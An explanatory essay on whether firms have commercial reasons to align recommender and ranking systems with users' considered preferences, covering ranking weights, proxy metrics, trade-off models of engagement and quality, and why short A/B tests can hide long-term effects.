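# Commercial incentives for aligning deployed recommender and ranking systems

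## What do recommender systems optimise, and what would aligning one mean?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user from a very large number. The items may be posts in a social media feed, videos on a homepage, songs, news articles or products in an online shop. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. Modern recommenders descend from the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s, which suggested to each person what people with similar tastes had liked. They now order much of what people see on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. Facebook ranks posts for more than two billion users, according to its owner, Meta.

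Firms tune recommender systems on measures they can count within days, such as clicks, comments, minutes watched and return visits. Critics have long argued that these measures only loosely reflect what users care about. If a system that served users better also earned more money, firms would have reason to build it without outside pressure, but they might not if it earned less or took years to earn more. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the systems rank items and how firms decide to change the ranking.

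### The ranking pipeline

Most large recommenders share a basic design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, drawing on public documents and their own work at several platforms. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. The system then selects from the remaining items in stages, because it has to show results almost at once. Zou and Sun (2025) point out in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* that a method that took minutes would be useless however good its choices.

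The system first gathers candidates, using fast and fairly crude methods to narrow a stock that may run to billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X published in 2025 and describe a pool of about 1,700 posts per request, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Pinterest retrieves about 2,000 items, according to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026).

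Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to click, like, comment on, share, hide or report each candidate item. Such actions on single items are usually called engagement, which also includes time spent watching or reading. Meta says Facebook's feed uses over 100 prediction models. Some predict unwelcome reactions, and others predict how the user would answer a survey about whether a post was "worth your time".

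Next the system combines the predictions into one number, the ranking score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action (or a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing), and each w is the weight the firm gives that action. Items with higher scores appear nearer the top. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Baseline and Incremental*, 2026) give this formula for Instagram's feed, but note that the deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms together. Li and Gao (*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, 2026) describe prediction as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In the code that Twitter, now X, released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 gave a reply 5.

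JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's walk through the August code, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. The weight of −234 on a report to moderators therefore doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some readers concluded. The chance that a given viewer will report a given post is tiny, so it needs a large weight to affect the order at all.

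After computing the sum, the system makes final adjustments, which often concern the list as a whole. On X, by JOPR's reading, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. The system then filters again and mixes in advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer caution against reading too much into public code. In the release they audited, settings outside the code could override the 75% factor, and they found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. Published weights therefore show how such a system is built more reliably than they show what it does on a given day.

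### One changed weight

Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a tap on "not interested" −10, and two posts compete for the top of a feed.

| | Click | Comment | "Not interested" | Score at −10 | Score at −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a furious political thread | 20% | 6% | 1.0% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Post B, a guide to repairing a bicycle | 22% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Post A, the thread, scores 1 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.06 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.40. Post B, the guide, scores 1 × 0.22 + 5 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.002 = 0.30. The thread ranks first because of its higher comment score. If the firm changes the weight on "not interested" from −10 to −30 and keeps the same posts, user and prediction models, the thread falls to 0.20 and the guide to 0.26. The order flips once the penalty passes 22.5.

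Only the ratios between weights matter here, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. A change in one weight is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another outsider's reading of X's public code, Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, which alone would suggest a tougher line on unwanted posts. But the weight on a like seems to have risen too, from 0.5 in JOPR's reading to 0.708 in Mick's. If both readings are right, the "not interested" penalty fell from about 86 times the weight on a like to about 79 times.

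### From engagement to revenue

Zou and Sun reviewed 228 papers on recommenders that firms had tested on live users. They distinguish shops, where the recommender optimises fairly directly for the value of goods sold, from content platforms, where it optimises for users' time and loyalty. Content platforms make money from loyalty through advertising or memberships, and this depends on retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Firms measure retention by daily active users, sessions per user or next-day return. A click on a post earns a social network almost nothing by itself, but a user who returns the next day sees more advertisements or has a reason to renew a subscription.

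Stray and colleagues observe that tuning content does not translate directly into revenue in many settings, and that advertising-funded services often use separate recommenders for content and advertisements, with different objectives (the quantities a firm trains or tunes a system to increase). A team that ranks posts therefore usually works towards metrics that the firm believes will lead to revenue, rather than towards revenue itself.

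Zhou and colleagues write that Pinterest traditionally set its weights by having engineers analyse past data and run repeated experiments, after which decision makers chose among conflicting results. A change took weeks to months, and the weights then often stayed the same for a long time. Weights change faster elsewhere. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already updated its weights once since releasing its code in 2023.

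Software now does more of this work. Instagram uses an automatic search that tunes weights against a few "north-star" metrics. Pinterest has built a system that sets new weights for each request, which raised the number of successful sessions by 0.13%. It gives managers a single setting for trading off saved items against views of related ones. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes AI agents that tune ranking weights and find interactions that human engineers had missed. People still choose the objectives in the Instagram and Pinterest systems.

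### How a change launches

The deciding test is nearly always an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in the version they see, so a difference in behaviour is probably due to the change. *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a typical case, in which engineers tested a new prediction model for Discover, a feed with hundreds of millions of daily users. They ran seven-day tests on 1% of traffic and looked for gains in daily active users and items viewed.

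Very small gains can decide a launch on a platform as large as Instagram. Instagram approved three of the changes that Chen and colleagues describe, two of them as parts of larger bundles, based on increases in sessions of between 0.03% and 0.07%. The team prefers sessions to other measures because each session is a separate decision to come back, so the number is hard to inflate just by reordering the feed.

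A change must also not worsen any guardrail metric beyond a set limit, whatever else it improves. Firms can build these limits into the choice of weights. The method in *ACT* (2025) searches a grid of possible weights, keeps the settings that satisfy every guardrail by an offline estimate, and picks the one with the smallest weights overall. It can repeat this daily. Guardrails protect different things depending on who writes them. Stray and colleagues describe limits that stop later teams from undoing an improvement in, say, the diversity of a news feed. A limit on lost viewing time works the same way and could block a change that users would welcome.

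Metrics can still conflict within these limits, and Stray and colleagues report that people inside the firm then negotiate over whether a gain on one justifies a loss on another. For example, Meta launched a change on Instagram that favours recommended posts for which the viewer is likely to tap "see more". It raised a measure of users' interest in posts from accounts they do not follow by 0.63% and reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%. A later experiment found no significant effect on sessions. Meta was therefore willing to give up a little viewing time for a better feed, at least where this did not seem to reduce return visits.

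### Three targets

Recommender alignment means making a recommender serve its users' considered preferences and avoid harming them or others. The term covers three possible targets, which need separating.

The first is what users want in the moment. If someone taps on a video at one in the morning, that is decent evidence that they wanted to see it then.

Considered preferences are what users would choose for themselves on reflection. Someone who scrolls until midnight may wish the next morning that the feed had ended sooner. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon call for systems that follow such preferences, meaning what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) refers to "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and suggests measuring them through the settings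 people choose, the accounts they follow, and their answers to surveys. It treats widespread regret, or reports of lost self-control, as signs that a design is failing its users.

The third target is externalities, which are costs or benefits to people other than the firm and the user. A user can enjoy a false rumour about a neighbour, believe it, and on reflection still be glad to have read it, even though it harms the neighbour. A recommender that served the second target perfectly would not prevent this harm.

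### Why the proxy comes apart from the target

Firms cannot observe considered preferences directly, so they use a proxy metric, an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters. The proxy may work well across ordinary items, since people tend to click on things they value. However, a ranking system shows only the top few of a thousand or more items, and an item can reach the top because it is valuable or because it has some other pull, such as a misleading headline. Suppose an item's click score is its value plus this other pull, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Then an item whose click score is four points above average has, on average, two points of extra value and two of extra pull. The more selective the system is, the wider the gap between click score and value at the top. If the pull harms users, strong selection can even leave them worse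 off. The people who make the items also adapt to the metric. Stray and colleagues compare this to teachers teaching to the test once exam results decide pupils' progress, an effect known as Goodhart's law. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies. X's description of the label says that predicted replies to such posts do not count, though the public code does not show whether the last switch is on.

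Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study of 715 X users that shows a proxy of this sort going wrong. The researchers surveyed the users on 19 basic values, then compared each user's feed of followed accounts with the feed X's algorithm selected. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. People respond to what angers them, and the system counts the response as interest. However, a user's stated values are not quite the same as the preferences they would hold on reflection. Someone may want to hear from opponents, and Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, warns that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that merely echo their users. The study measures a gap between engagement and values, but it is harder to say how much worse off that gap leaves people.

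### Which targets might pay

The way firms test changes suggests a hypothesis about which targets they have reason to pursue. Serving what users want in the moment should pay, because the extra clicks and minutes appear within a week in the group that received the change. Serving users' considered preferences should pay in part. A user who regrets the time spent may eventually leave or cancel, but perhaps months later and for several reasons at once, and many people keep returning to a feed they complain about.

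Harm to other people probably seldom costs the firm money. The neighbour in the rumour may not use the platform at all. If they do, they could be in either group of an A/B test, or the rumour may spread from one group to the other, so the comparison can miss the harm entirely. The harm then affects the firm's finances only in some other way, such as advertisers withdrawing or a court awarding damages.

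This conjecture about incentives would look wrong if feeds that users endorse on reflection brought more visits within an ordinary test, or if firms regularly lost users and revenue over harm to outsiders.

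## If aligned recommenders are valuable, why do firms not already have them?

The firms that run large recommenders employ thousands of engineers and launch even changes that raise visits by only a few hundredths of a per cent. If a feed that served users' considered preferences also earned more money, one of them should have built it by now. Vendrov and Nixon raised this puzzle on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2019. Their main reason for working on recommenders was that the work should also help to align more advanced AI, and they gave an economic explanation for why firms had not already done it.

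### Low value, difficulty or free-riding

If aligning recommenders were lucrative and easy, firms would already have done it. This argument is adapted from the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in finance that obvious profits do not last because somebody takes them. Vendrov and Nixon conclude that at least one of three things must be true: aligned recommenders are not worth much money, aligning them is extremely difficult and expensive, or the solution is a public good, which others can use without paying for it, so each firm waits for another to bear the cost.

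Vendrov and Nixon conclude that firms lack aligned recommenders partly because they are hard to build and partly because firms free-ride, waiting for others to do the risky research. They cite AlexNet, the neural network that popularised deep learning for recognising images. Google neither invented nor funded it, but invested heavily once it had worked. Vendrov and Nixon see the same pattern in the seed company Monsanto and the gene-editing method CRISPR, with firms avoiding research while it is risky and investing after the breakthrough. They therefore predict that once there is enough evidence that aligned recommenders are practical and profitable, technology companies and investors will commit large amounts of money and talent. On this model, aligned recommenders are inevitable, and outsiders can only affect how soon they arrive.

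Vendrov and Nixon's median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring the threshold three years closer. In their best case, a single paper or prototype taking one to three person-years would bring it five years closer. In their worst case, the firms were already doing everything useful and extra money would be wasted. They gave no date for the threshold, which makes the prediction hard to refute. They put the chance at about 30% that the model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermines their analysis.

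The argument also contains little on the difference between value to users and value to firms. Vendrov and Nixon estimate that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million person-years every year. If alignment made that time 1% better, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. But a firm earns money from this only if happier users visit more, stay longer as customers or pay more, so a large benefit to users could bring the firm almost no benefit.

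Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether there was a large benefit to users. The post had originally blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. In the comments, Shah went through the four links offered as evidence. Two were news articles, one was about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones and cognition, where the effect could come from email as easily as from a recommender. Shah was not convinced either way about whether recommenders caused a major problem.

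Vendrov accepted that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", and a note conceding this was added to the post in October 2021. But Vendrov maintained that the main argument did not depend on this evidence, and that a system that followed people's considered judgement would be an improvement even if current systems did no particular harm. Shah also doubted that claim, since people asked for their considered judgement might strip out all the "unvirtuous fun" and then stop using the product. Shah saw no reason to expect altruists to do better than a firm's own staff unless the firm's incentives diverge from what is good for people.

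Another exchange under the post shows how hard it is to separate the difficulty of the problem from weak incentives. A commenter asked why Facebook did not offer a switch to turn off inflammatory political news, which the commenter thought was possible with existing technology. Vendrov guessed that 99% of users never touch such switches, so the feature would not change any metric Facebook tracks and no engineer or product manager would have a reason to add it. He also thought users would not trust the switch to leave in the stories they cared about. Vendrov still considered research the main bottleneck, and expected most companies to adopt a well-validated measure of user value even if it slowed short-term growth somewhat. But an engineer who ignores a feature because it would not change any metric is responding to an incentive, which remains until someone changes the metric.

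An engineer working on Netflix's recommender argued that alignment is difficult, and did not know what it would mean to measure how well a recommender is aligned with its users, beyond noting that they surely prefer its choices to random ones. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) still describes mainstream recommenders as generally lacking a principled account of whether a suggestion leaves the user better off.

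Vendrov later gave incentives more weight. He argues in his essay *The Tyranny of the Marginal User*, excerpted by the blogger Rosano, that a company with a billion users focuses on the next one, who is always about to close the app. In his account, the loyal users it neglects eventually leave, but by then everyone on the team has been promoted. If so, an aligned feed could be profitable for the company but unappealing to the people who would have to build it. The original three explanations leave out this possibility.

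### Four properties of an item

The 2019 argument treats alignment as one product that either pays or does not. The economist Tom Cunningham instead asks which kinds of content pay. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, draws on published experiments, leaked company documents and personal experience, and scores each item on several properties. Four of them matter most here:

- *Engagement* is the predicted probability that a given user will act on the item.
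- *Retentiveness* is how much seeing the item causes that user to keep returning over the long run. Nobody can observe it directly, so firms have to infer it from experiments.
- *Quality* is an objective measure of the item that does not depend on the viewer, such as whether its headline misleads or its source is trustworthy.
- *Sensitivity* is whether the item might offend or harm, as with nudity, abuse, hate speech or extreme partisanship.

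In Cunningham's account, the leaders of these firms care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get more of it. They rank by engagement because it helps retain users. In experiments, users given chronological feeds come back less often, so items that get more engagement must also tend to be better at bringing users back.

However, more engaging content tends to be lower quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the public evidence, following a one-day workshop with 18 participants, most of them from large platforms. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality on the company's own scale. Another found that users rated the posts with the widest reach "good for the world" less often than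 average, and "bad for the world" more often.

Some of these findings may overstate the conflict. Suppose engagement and quality were unrelated among all available posts, and a feed demoted low-quality ones. The only low-quality posts to reach users would be the highly engaging ones, so engagement and quality would look negatively related among the posts people saw. Cunningham could not tell whether the 2019 analysis covered all available posts or only those shown. The workshop participants knew of this problem and still thought there was often sufficient evidence of a real negative relationship.

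The most clickable headlines are plausibly false more often than average, because honest publishers can choose only from true headlines while dishonest ones can choose from anything they can invent. Readers learn to discount claims that sound too good, but they keep clicking because an intriguing headline is sometimes true. Engagement measures how good something looks at first sight. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by appearance alone, which would fill shops with good-looking but bland fruit.

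Users who keep seeing low-quality content may stop using the platform. Facebook found in most of its experiments that demoting clickbait, advertising farms and similar material raised long-run retention. The workshop participants generally believed that the same holds for many quality measures, but their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Cunningham helped write up the results.

Sensitive content tends to draw more engagement, and according to Cunningham, demoting it often lowers retention. Many users also say in surveys that they like it. An outside experiment that hid toxic posts from Facebook users is consistent with this, though Cunningham finds its results odd. Platforms demote such content anyway, for reasons that include a sense of duty and pressure from advertisers, app stores, regulators and employees. Cunningham estimates that moderation often makes up around 5%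 of their total costs, while the effects on retention are typically closer to 0.1% or less.

### Deriving the trade-off curve

These observations fit into a small model, which Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, works out in general form. Measure each property in standard deviations from the average candidate item, and assume that all of them follow bell curves jointly. The system scores every item as

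score = e + w·x

where e is engagement, x is another property such as quality, and w is the weight on it. It then shows a fixed share of the candidates, those with the highest scores.

Under these assumptions, the shown items exceed the average on any property in proportion to that property's correlation with the score. Write γ for the correlation between e and x, and ρₑ and ρₓ for the correlations of e and x with retentiveness. The averages among shown items are then

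engagement: E = k(1 + wγ) / D

other property: X = k(w + γ) / D

retentiveness: R = k(ρₑ + wρₓ) / D

with D = √(1 + w² + 2wγ). The constant k depends only on how selective the system is, and is about 2 when it shows the best 6% of candidates. Eliminating w from the first two lines gives the trade-off curve between engagement and the other property:

E² − 2γEX + X² = k²(1 − γ²)

This is an ellipse whose shape depends on γ. If γ is 0.9, ranking by engagement alone achieves 90% of the highest possible X, so the choice of weights hardly matters. Cunningham calls this a tight trade-off. If γ is negative, ranking by engagement pushes X below the average of the candidate pool, so the weights matter a great deal.

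The formula for R shows when a change pays. Starting from a pure engagement ranking, a small positive weight on x raises retentiveness if

ρₓ > γρₑ

The right-hand side is how retentive we would expect x to be from its link with engagement alone. For quality, γ is negative, so the right-hand side is negative too. Quality can therefore be uncorrelated with retentiveness in the raw data and still be worth some weight. For sensitivity, γ is positive, and a small demotion reduces retention only if sensitivity is more retentive than its link with engagement alone would predict.

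In an invented example, engagement correlates 0.4 with retentiveness, −0.3 with quality and 0.3 with sensitivity. Retentiveness correlates 0.2 with quality and 0.3 with sensitivity, and quality and sensitivity are uncorrelated. A firm that ranks only by engagement tries adding a weight of 0.5 on quality and, separately, a weight of −0.5 on sensitivity.

| Ranking | Engagement | Quality | Sensitivity | Retentiveness |
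|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 2.00 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Quality promoted | 1.74 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Sensitivity demoted | 1.74 | −0.62 | −0.41 | 0.51 |

Promoting quality and demoting sensitive content reduce engagement by exactly the same amount, but the first brings users back more often and the second drives some of them away. A team that watched only clicks and comments could not tell the two changes apart.

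Promoting quality also increases retention only up to a point. With these figures, retentiveness peaks at 1.04 when the weight on quality is about 0.70, and falls to 0.82 if the weight rises to 2. A firm interested only in retention would stop at 0.70 even if its users, or society, would be better off with more. If the same firm chose only the weight on sensitivity, it would promote sensitive items rather than demote them, with a weight of about 0.58.

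The result for sensitive content is the less secure of the two. Cunningham lists the correlation between sensitivity and retentiveness as zero in a summary table but describes it as positive in the essay's text. With a correlation of zero, the demotion in the example would raise retentiveness slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82. A small demotion lowers retentiveness only if the correlation exceeds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Cunningham gives the signs of these correlations but not their sizes, and the correlations may well differ between, say, nudity and hate speech.

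The model also simplifies a real feed by assuming that items affect retention independently of one another and that every ranking shows the same number of items, whereas users who dislike a feed will see fewer. The assumption of bell curves matters less, since several other distributions gave roughly egg-shaped curves in Cunningham's simulations.

This account makes the 2019 argument about difficulty more precise. A better quality classifier's predictions differ more between good and bad items, so a firm can gain more quality for the same loss of engagement. Research that improves these classifiers could therefore make alignment profitable where it previously was not. But a better detector of sensitive content would not by itself give a retention-maximising firm any reason to demote that content.

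Cunningham offers two reasons why firms have been slow to pursue quality, even if it pays. First, predicting engagement is a well-defined engineering problem with a record of success, while judging quality is open-ended and hard to validate, and some engineers regard it as paternalistic. Second, firms fear taking sides. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for using human judgement to pick trending topics, the company replaced many projects that relied on it with automatic systems. In 2020 managers told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality".

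Even a firm with no such qualms would struggle to find the best weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimating them requires many large, long-running experiments, so firms can explore only a small part of the possible range. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but biased by differences between users that the firm cannot see. Workshop participants reached no consensus on the best way to estimate the weights.

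### Users in two minds

Cunningham's firm knows what it wants but finds it hard to measure. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform that wants its users to be happy but harms them by misreading their behaviour. They compare the user to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. Its maker would face the same problem as the host, even with no advertising to sell.

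Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side, and they treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, which they call "moreishness", the item hooks the impulsive side and the user goes straight on to the next one. An item is worth v on average while the reflective side is interested and nothing afterwards. The time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere.

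A session then has two parts. The user first consumes items they want, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and gains v − W on each. After that they keep scrolling on impulse for another p/(1 − p) items and lose W on each. Hence

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side foresees all this and stays away if the net value would be negative. Take v = 1.5 and W = 1.

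| Feed | q | p | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from five items to six, so the platform cannot tell from session length that one makes the user better off and the other makes them worse off. If it keeps increasing moreishness, engagement rises until the user gets no net value from visiting. Any further increase makes the user quit, which would surprise a firm that had seen only rising engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

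More generally, a platform chooses among the combinations of p, q and v that its content allows. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must be more moreish, hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of the second case. Moreishness is not always bad, since people can also value the items that hook them, and engagement and welfare then rise together up to a point.

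Maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds α, and average values all lie within β of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

2β × (session length at the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.02, v₀ = 1.5 and a best session of five items, the loss is at most 0.28, out of a net value of about 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

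As described earlier, real firms look beyond session length and put great weight on whether people come back. The model suggests that this should help. Users differ in how good their alternatives are, so a more moreish feed drives away those with the best alternatives first. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign. But this protects users only partly, because someone who gets a little out of each visit keeps visiting, and a firm that earns money from time spent has no reason in this model to give that person more.

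Users might instead try to train the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to examine what this would take. Suppose someone at work wants calm music, but a favourite singer's songs keep them listening twice as long. An algorithm that maximises listening will play the singer unless the user refuses those songs more than half the time, and with each refusal the user gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead succeed, while the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. Even a small signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes the task much easier. This result gives some theoretical support to the switches that Vendrov guesses hardly anyone uses.

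### What each explanation predicts

These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is worth little to firms | Feeds that users endorse bring no extra visits or revenue, even after a year or more | Lasting gains in retention or revenue from such feeds |
| Alignment is hard | Firms adopt good measures of user value soon after they become available, without outside pressure | Firms have validated measures and leave them unused |
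| The research is a public good | Firms quickly copy published methods but fund little of the research | Firms pay for the research and keep the results to themselves |
| It depends on the content | Demoting low-quality items raises retention, and demoting sensitive items often lowers it | Both kinds of demotion affect retention in the same way |
| Behaviour misleads firms | Some changes lengthen sessions while satisfaction falls, and visits drop later | Session length and satisfaction reliably move together |

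A two-week test that finds no benefit is consistent with every row of the table, because a real gain may take longer to appear. A gain that lasts a year would be strong evidence against the view that alignment is worth little, but only for the kind of change tested. For example, a firm that gains from demoting clickbait still has almost no evidence about whether demoting hate speech would be profitable.

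How firms use the measures they already have is better evidence about Vendrov and Nixon's threshold. If difficulty is the main obstacle, a firm that learns to predict what users value should use those predictions even where doing so loses some clicks. If the firm shelves them because a short-term metric fell, the obstacle is how the firm makes decisions, and another research breakthrough may not remove it.

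## Why can short experiments hide the value of a better objective?

When a firm shelves a change because a metric fell, it has usually tested the change for two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The experts all said that their firms care most about results over quarters or years, which such tests are too short to show. Teams therefore measure an effect over a week or two and extrapolate.

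Even a large, careful short experiment can hide the value of a better objective. Its metric may reward something bad from the first day, or it may be sensible but respond too slowly.

### A bug that raised revenue

A bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, shows how metrics can mislead. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which the bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives were then pursuing a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by those goals the bug looked like a success. But people were searching again because their first search had failed, and clicking on advertisements because these were now among the more relevant things on the page.

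Kohavi and colleagues looked for a better metric by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test cannot measure a change's effect on the number of users, because the firm decides how many users go into each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since they can rise when people are struggling and fall when people give up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, much as YouTube replaced clicks with watch time.

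Sessions per user respond slowly. When Bing later made its results worse on purpose, users first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A team that looked only at the first days would have seen users become more active.

Averages per user can also hide the loss of users. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing more advertisements raised revenue per user by 43% and searches per user by 3.3%, while the number of active users fell. If mostly light users leave, the average number of searches per user rises even when nobody searches more.

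### Why effects arrive late

Users need time to notice that a feed has improved or got worse, and more time to change their habits. Departures then accumulate, so if a change makes one extra user in a thousand quit each week, the loss is ten times larger after ten weeks than after one. The workshop participants said that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily active users.

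Suppose a firm demotes clickbait. Visits fall by 0.5% at once because the feed has fewer tempting headlines, but they eventually rise by 1% as people come to trust the feed. If half of the remaining gain arrives each month, the net effect after t months, in per cent, is

−0.5 + (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

| Time since the change | Immediate loss | Delayed gain so far | Net effect on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −0.50% | +0.28% | −0.22% |
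| 1 month | −0.50% | +0.50% | 0 |
| 3 months | −0.50% | +0.88% | +0.38% |
| 1 year | −0.50% | +1.00% | +0.50% |

After about ten weeks, the firm has recovered all the visits it lost. But a loss of 0.22% would look like a clear failure on a platform such as Instagram, which has launched changes for gains of 0.03%.

Retraining adds further delay. Recommenders keep learning from what users do, and in an ordinary test the same model may train on data from both groups. If 1% of users see the new version, 99% of the new data comes from people using the old one, so the model hardly adapts to the new behaviour until after launch. Training a separate model on each group's data only partly solves this, because the test model then learns from far fewer people than it would after launch. Amazon's *Measuring service level learning effects in search via query randomized experiments* (2023) addresses the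 problem in search by assigning queries, instead of users, to the two versions. People who make videos and posts also adapt late, because they have little reason to change their work for a ranking that only 1% of users see.

Short tests also over-represent heavy users, who are the most likely to open the app during the test. Someone who stopped using the feed last year but might return to a better one does not appear in the data.

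### Google's ads study

Google's search advertising team developed a way to measure this kind of slow learning. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which the team calls ads blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect, called sightedness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain that running an A/B test for months is not enough to isolate this learning, because the immediate effect of a change drifts with the seasons and other system updates. This drift can be larger than the effect of the learning. The team found it practically impossible to correct for the drift statistically, so it changed the experiment's design.

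One group of users sees the new version for several months while a control group sees the old one. Then both groups see the old version. Because they now see the same advertisements, any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from what they learned earlier.

This method measures learning only after the treatment has ended. To track learning during the treatment, the team added another group that also sees the new version, but drew its members afresh each day from a large pool of people who otherwise see the old one. On any given day, both groups see the same system, but only the long-exposed group has months of experience with it. Suppose the control group clicks on 10% of advertisements, the fresh group on 11% and the long-exposed group on 11.6%. The immediate effect is one percentage point, and learning has added another 0.6 points.

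The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements in this way. Users' readiness to click moved along an exponential curve towards a new level, at roughly the same rate for all ten. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the study's main paper, whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked, including the pages these led to. The team could therefore build a model that predicted users' learning from quality measures available in a short test. The team had few data points, because each one required a study that usually lasted about three months.

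To turn learning into money, the team split revenue into six factors, which Gwern, in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, quotes from the paper:

revenue = users × (tasks / user) × (queries / task) × (ads / query) × (clicks / ad) × (cost / click)

Suppose Google removes the worst 10% of advertisements and clicks per advertisement immediately rise by 4%, because the remaining ones are better. With everything else unchanged, a short test would show revenue falling to 0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936 of its old level, a loss of 6.4%. If users learn to click 8% more often after the test ends, revenue would rise to 0.936 × 1.08 = 1.011 of its old level, a gain of 1.1%.

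Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to take these effects into account. Internal slides from Google (2023), which became public as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case, give the rule for valuing an advertisement:

long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − blindness cost

An advertiser who bids $2 for a click, with a predicted click rate of 3%, offers Google an expected six cents. If showing the advertisement loses Google seven cents from future clicks, Google earns more by leaving the space empty. The team also found strong learning effects on smartphones, and Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about 50% over two years.

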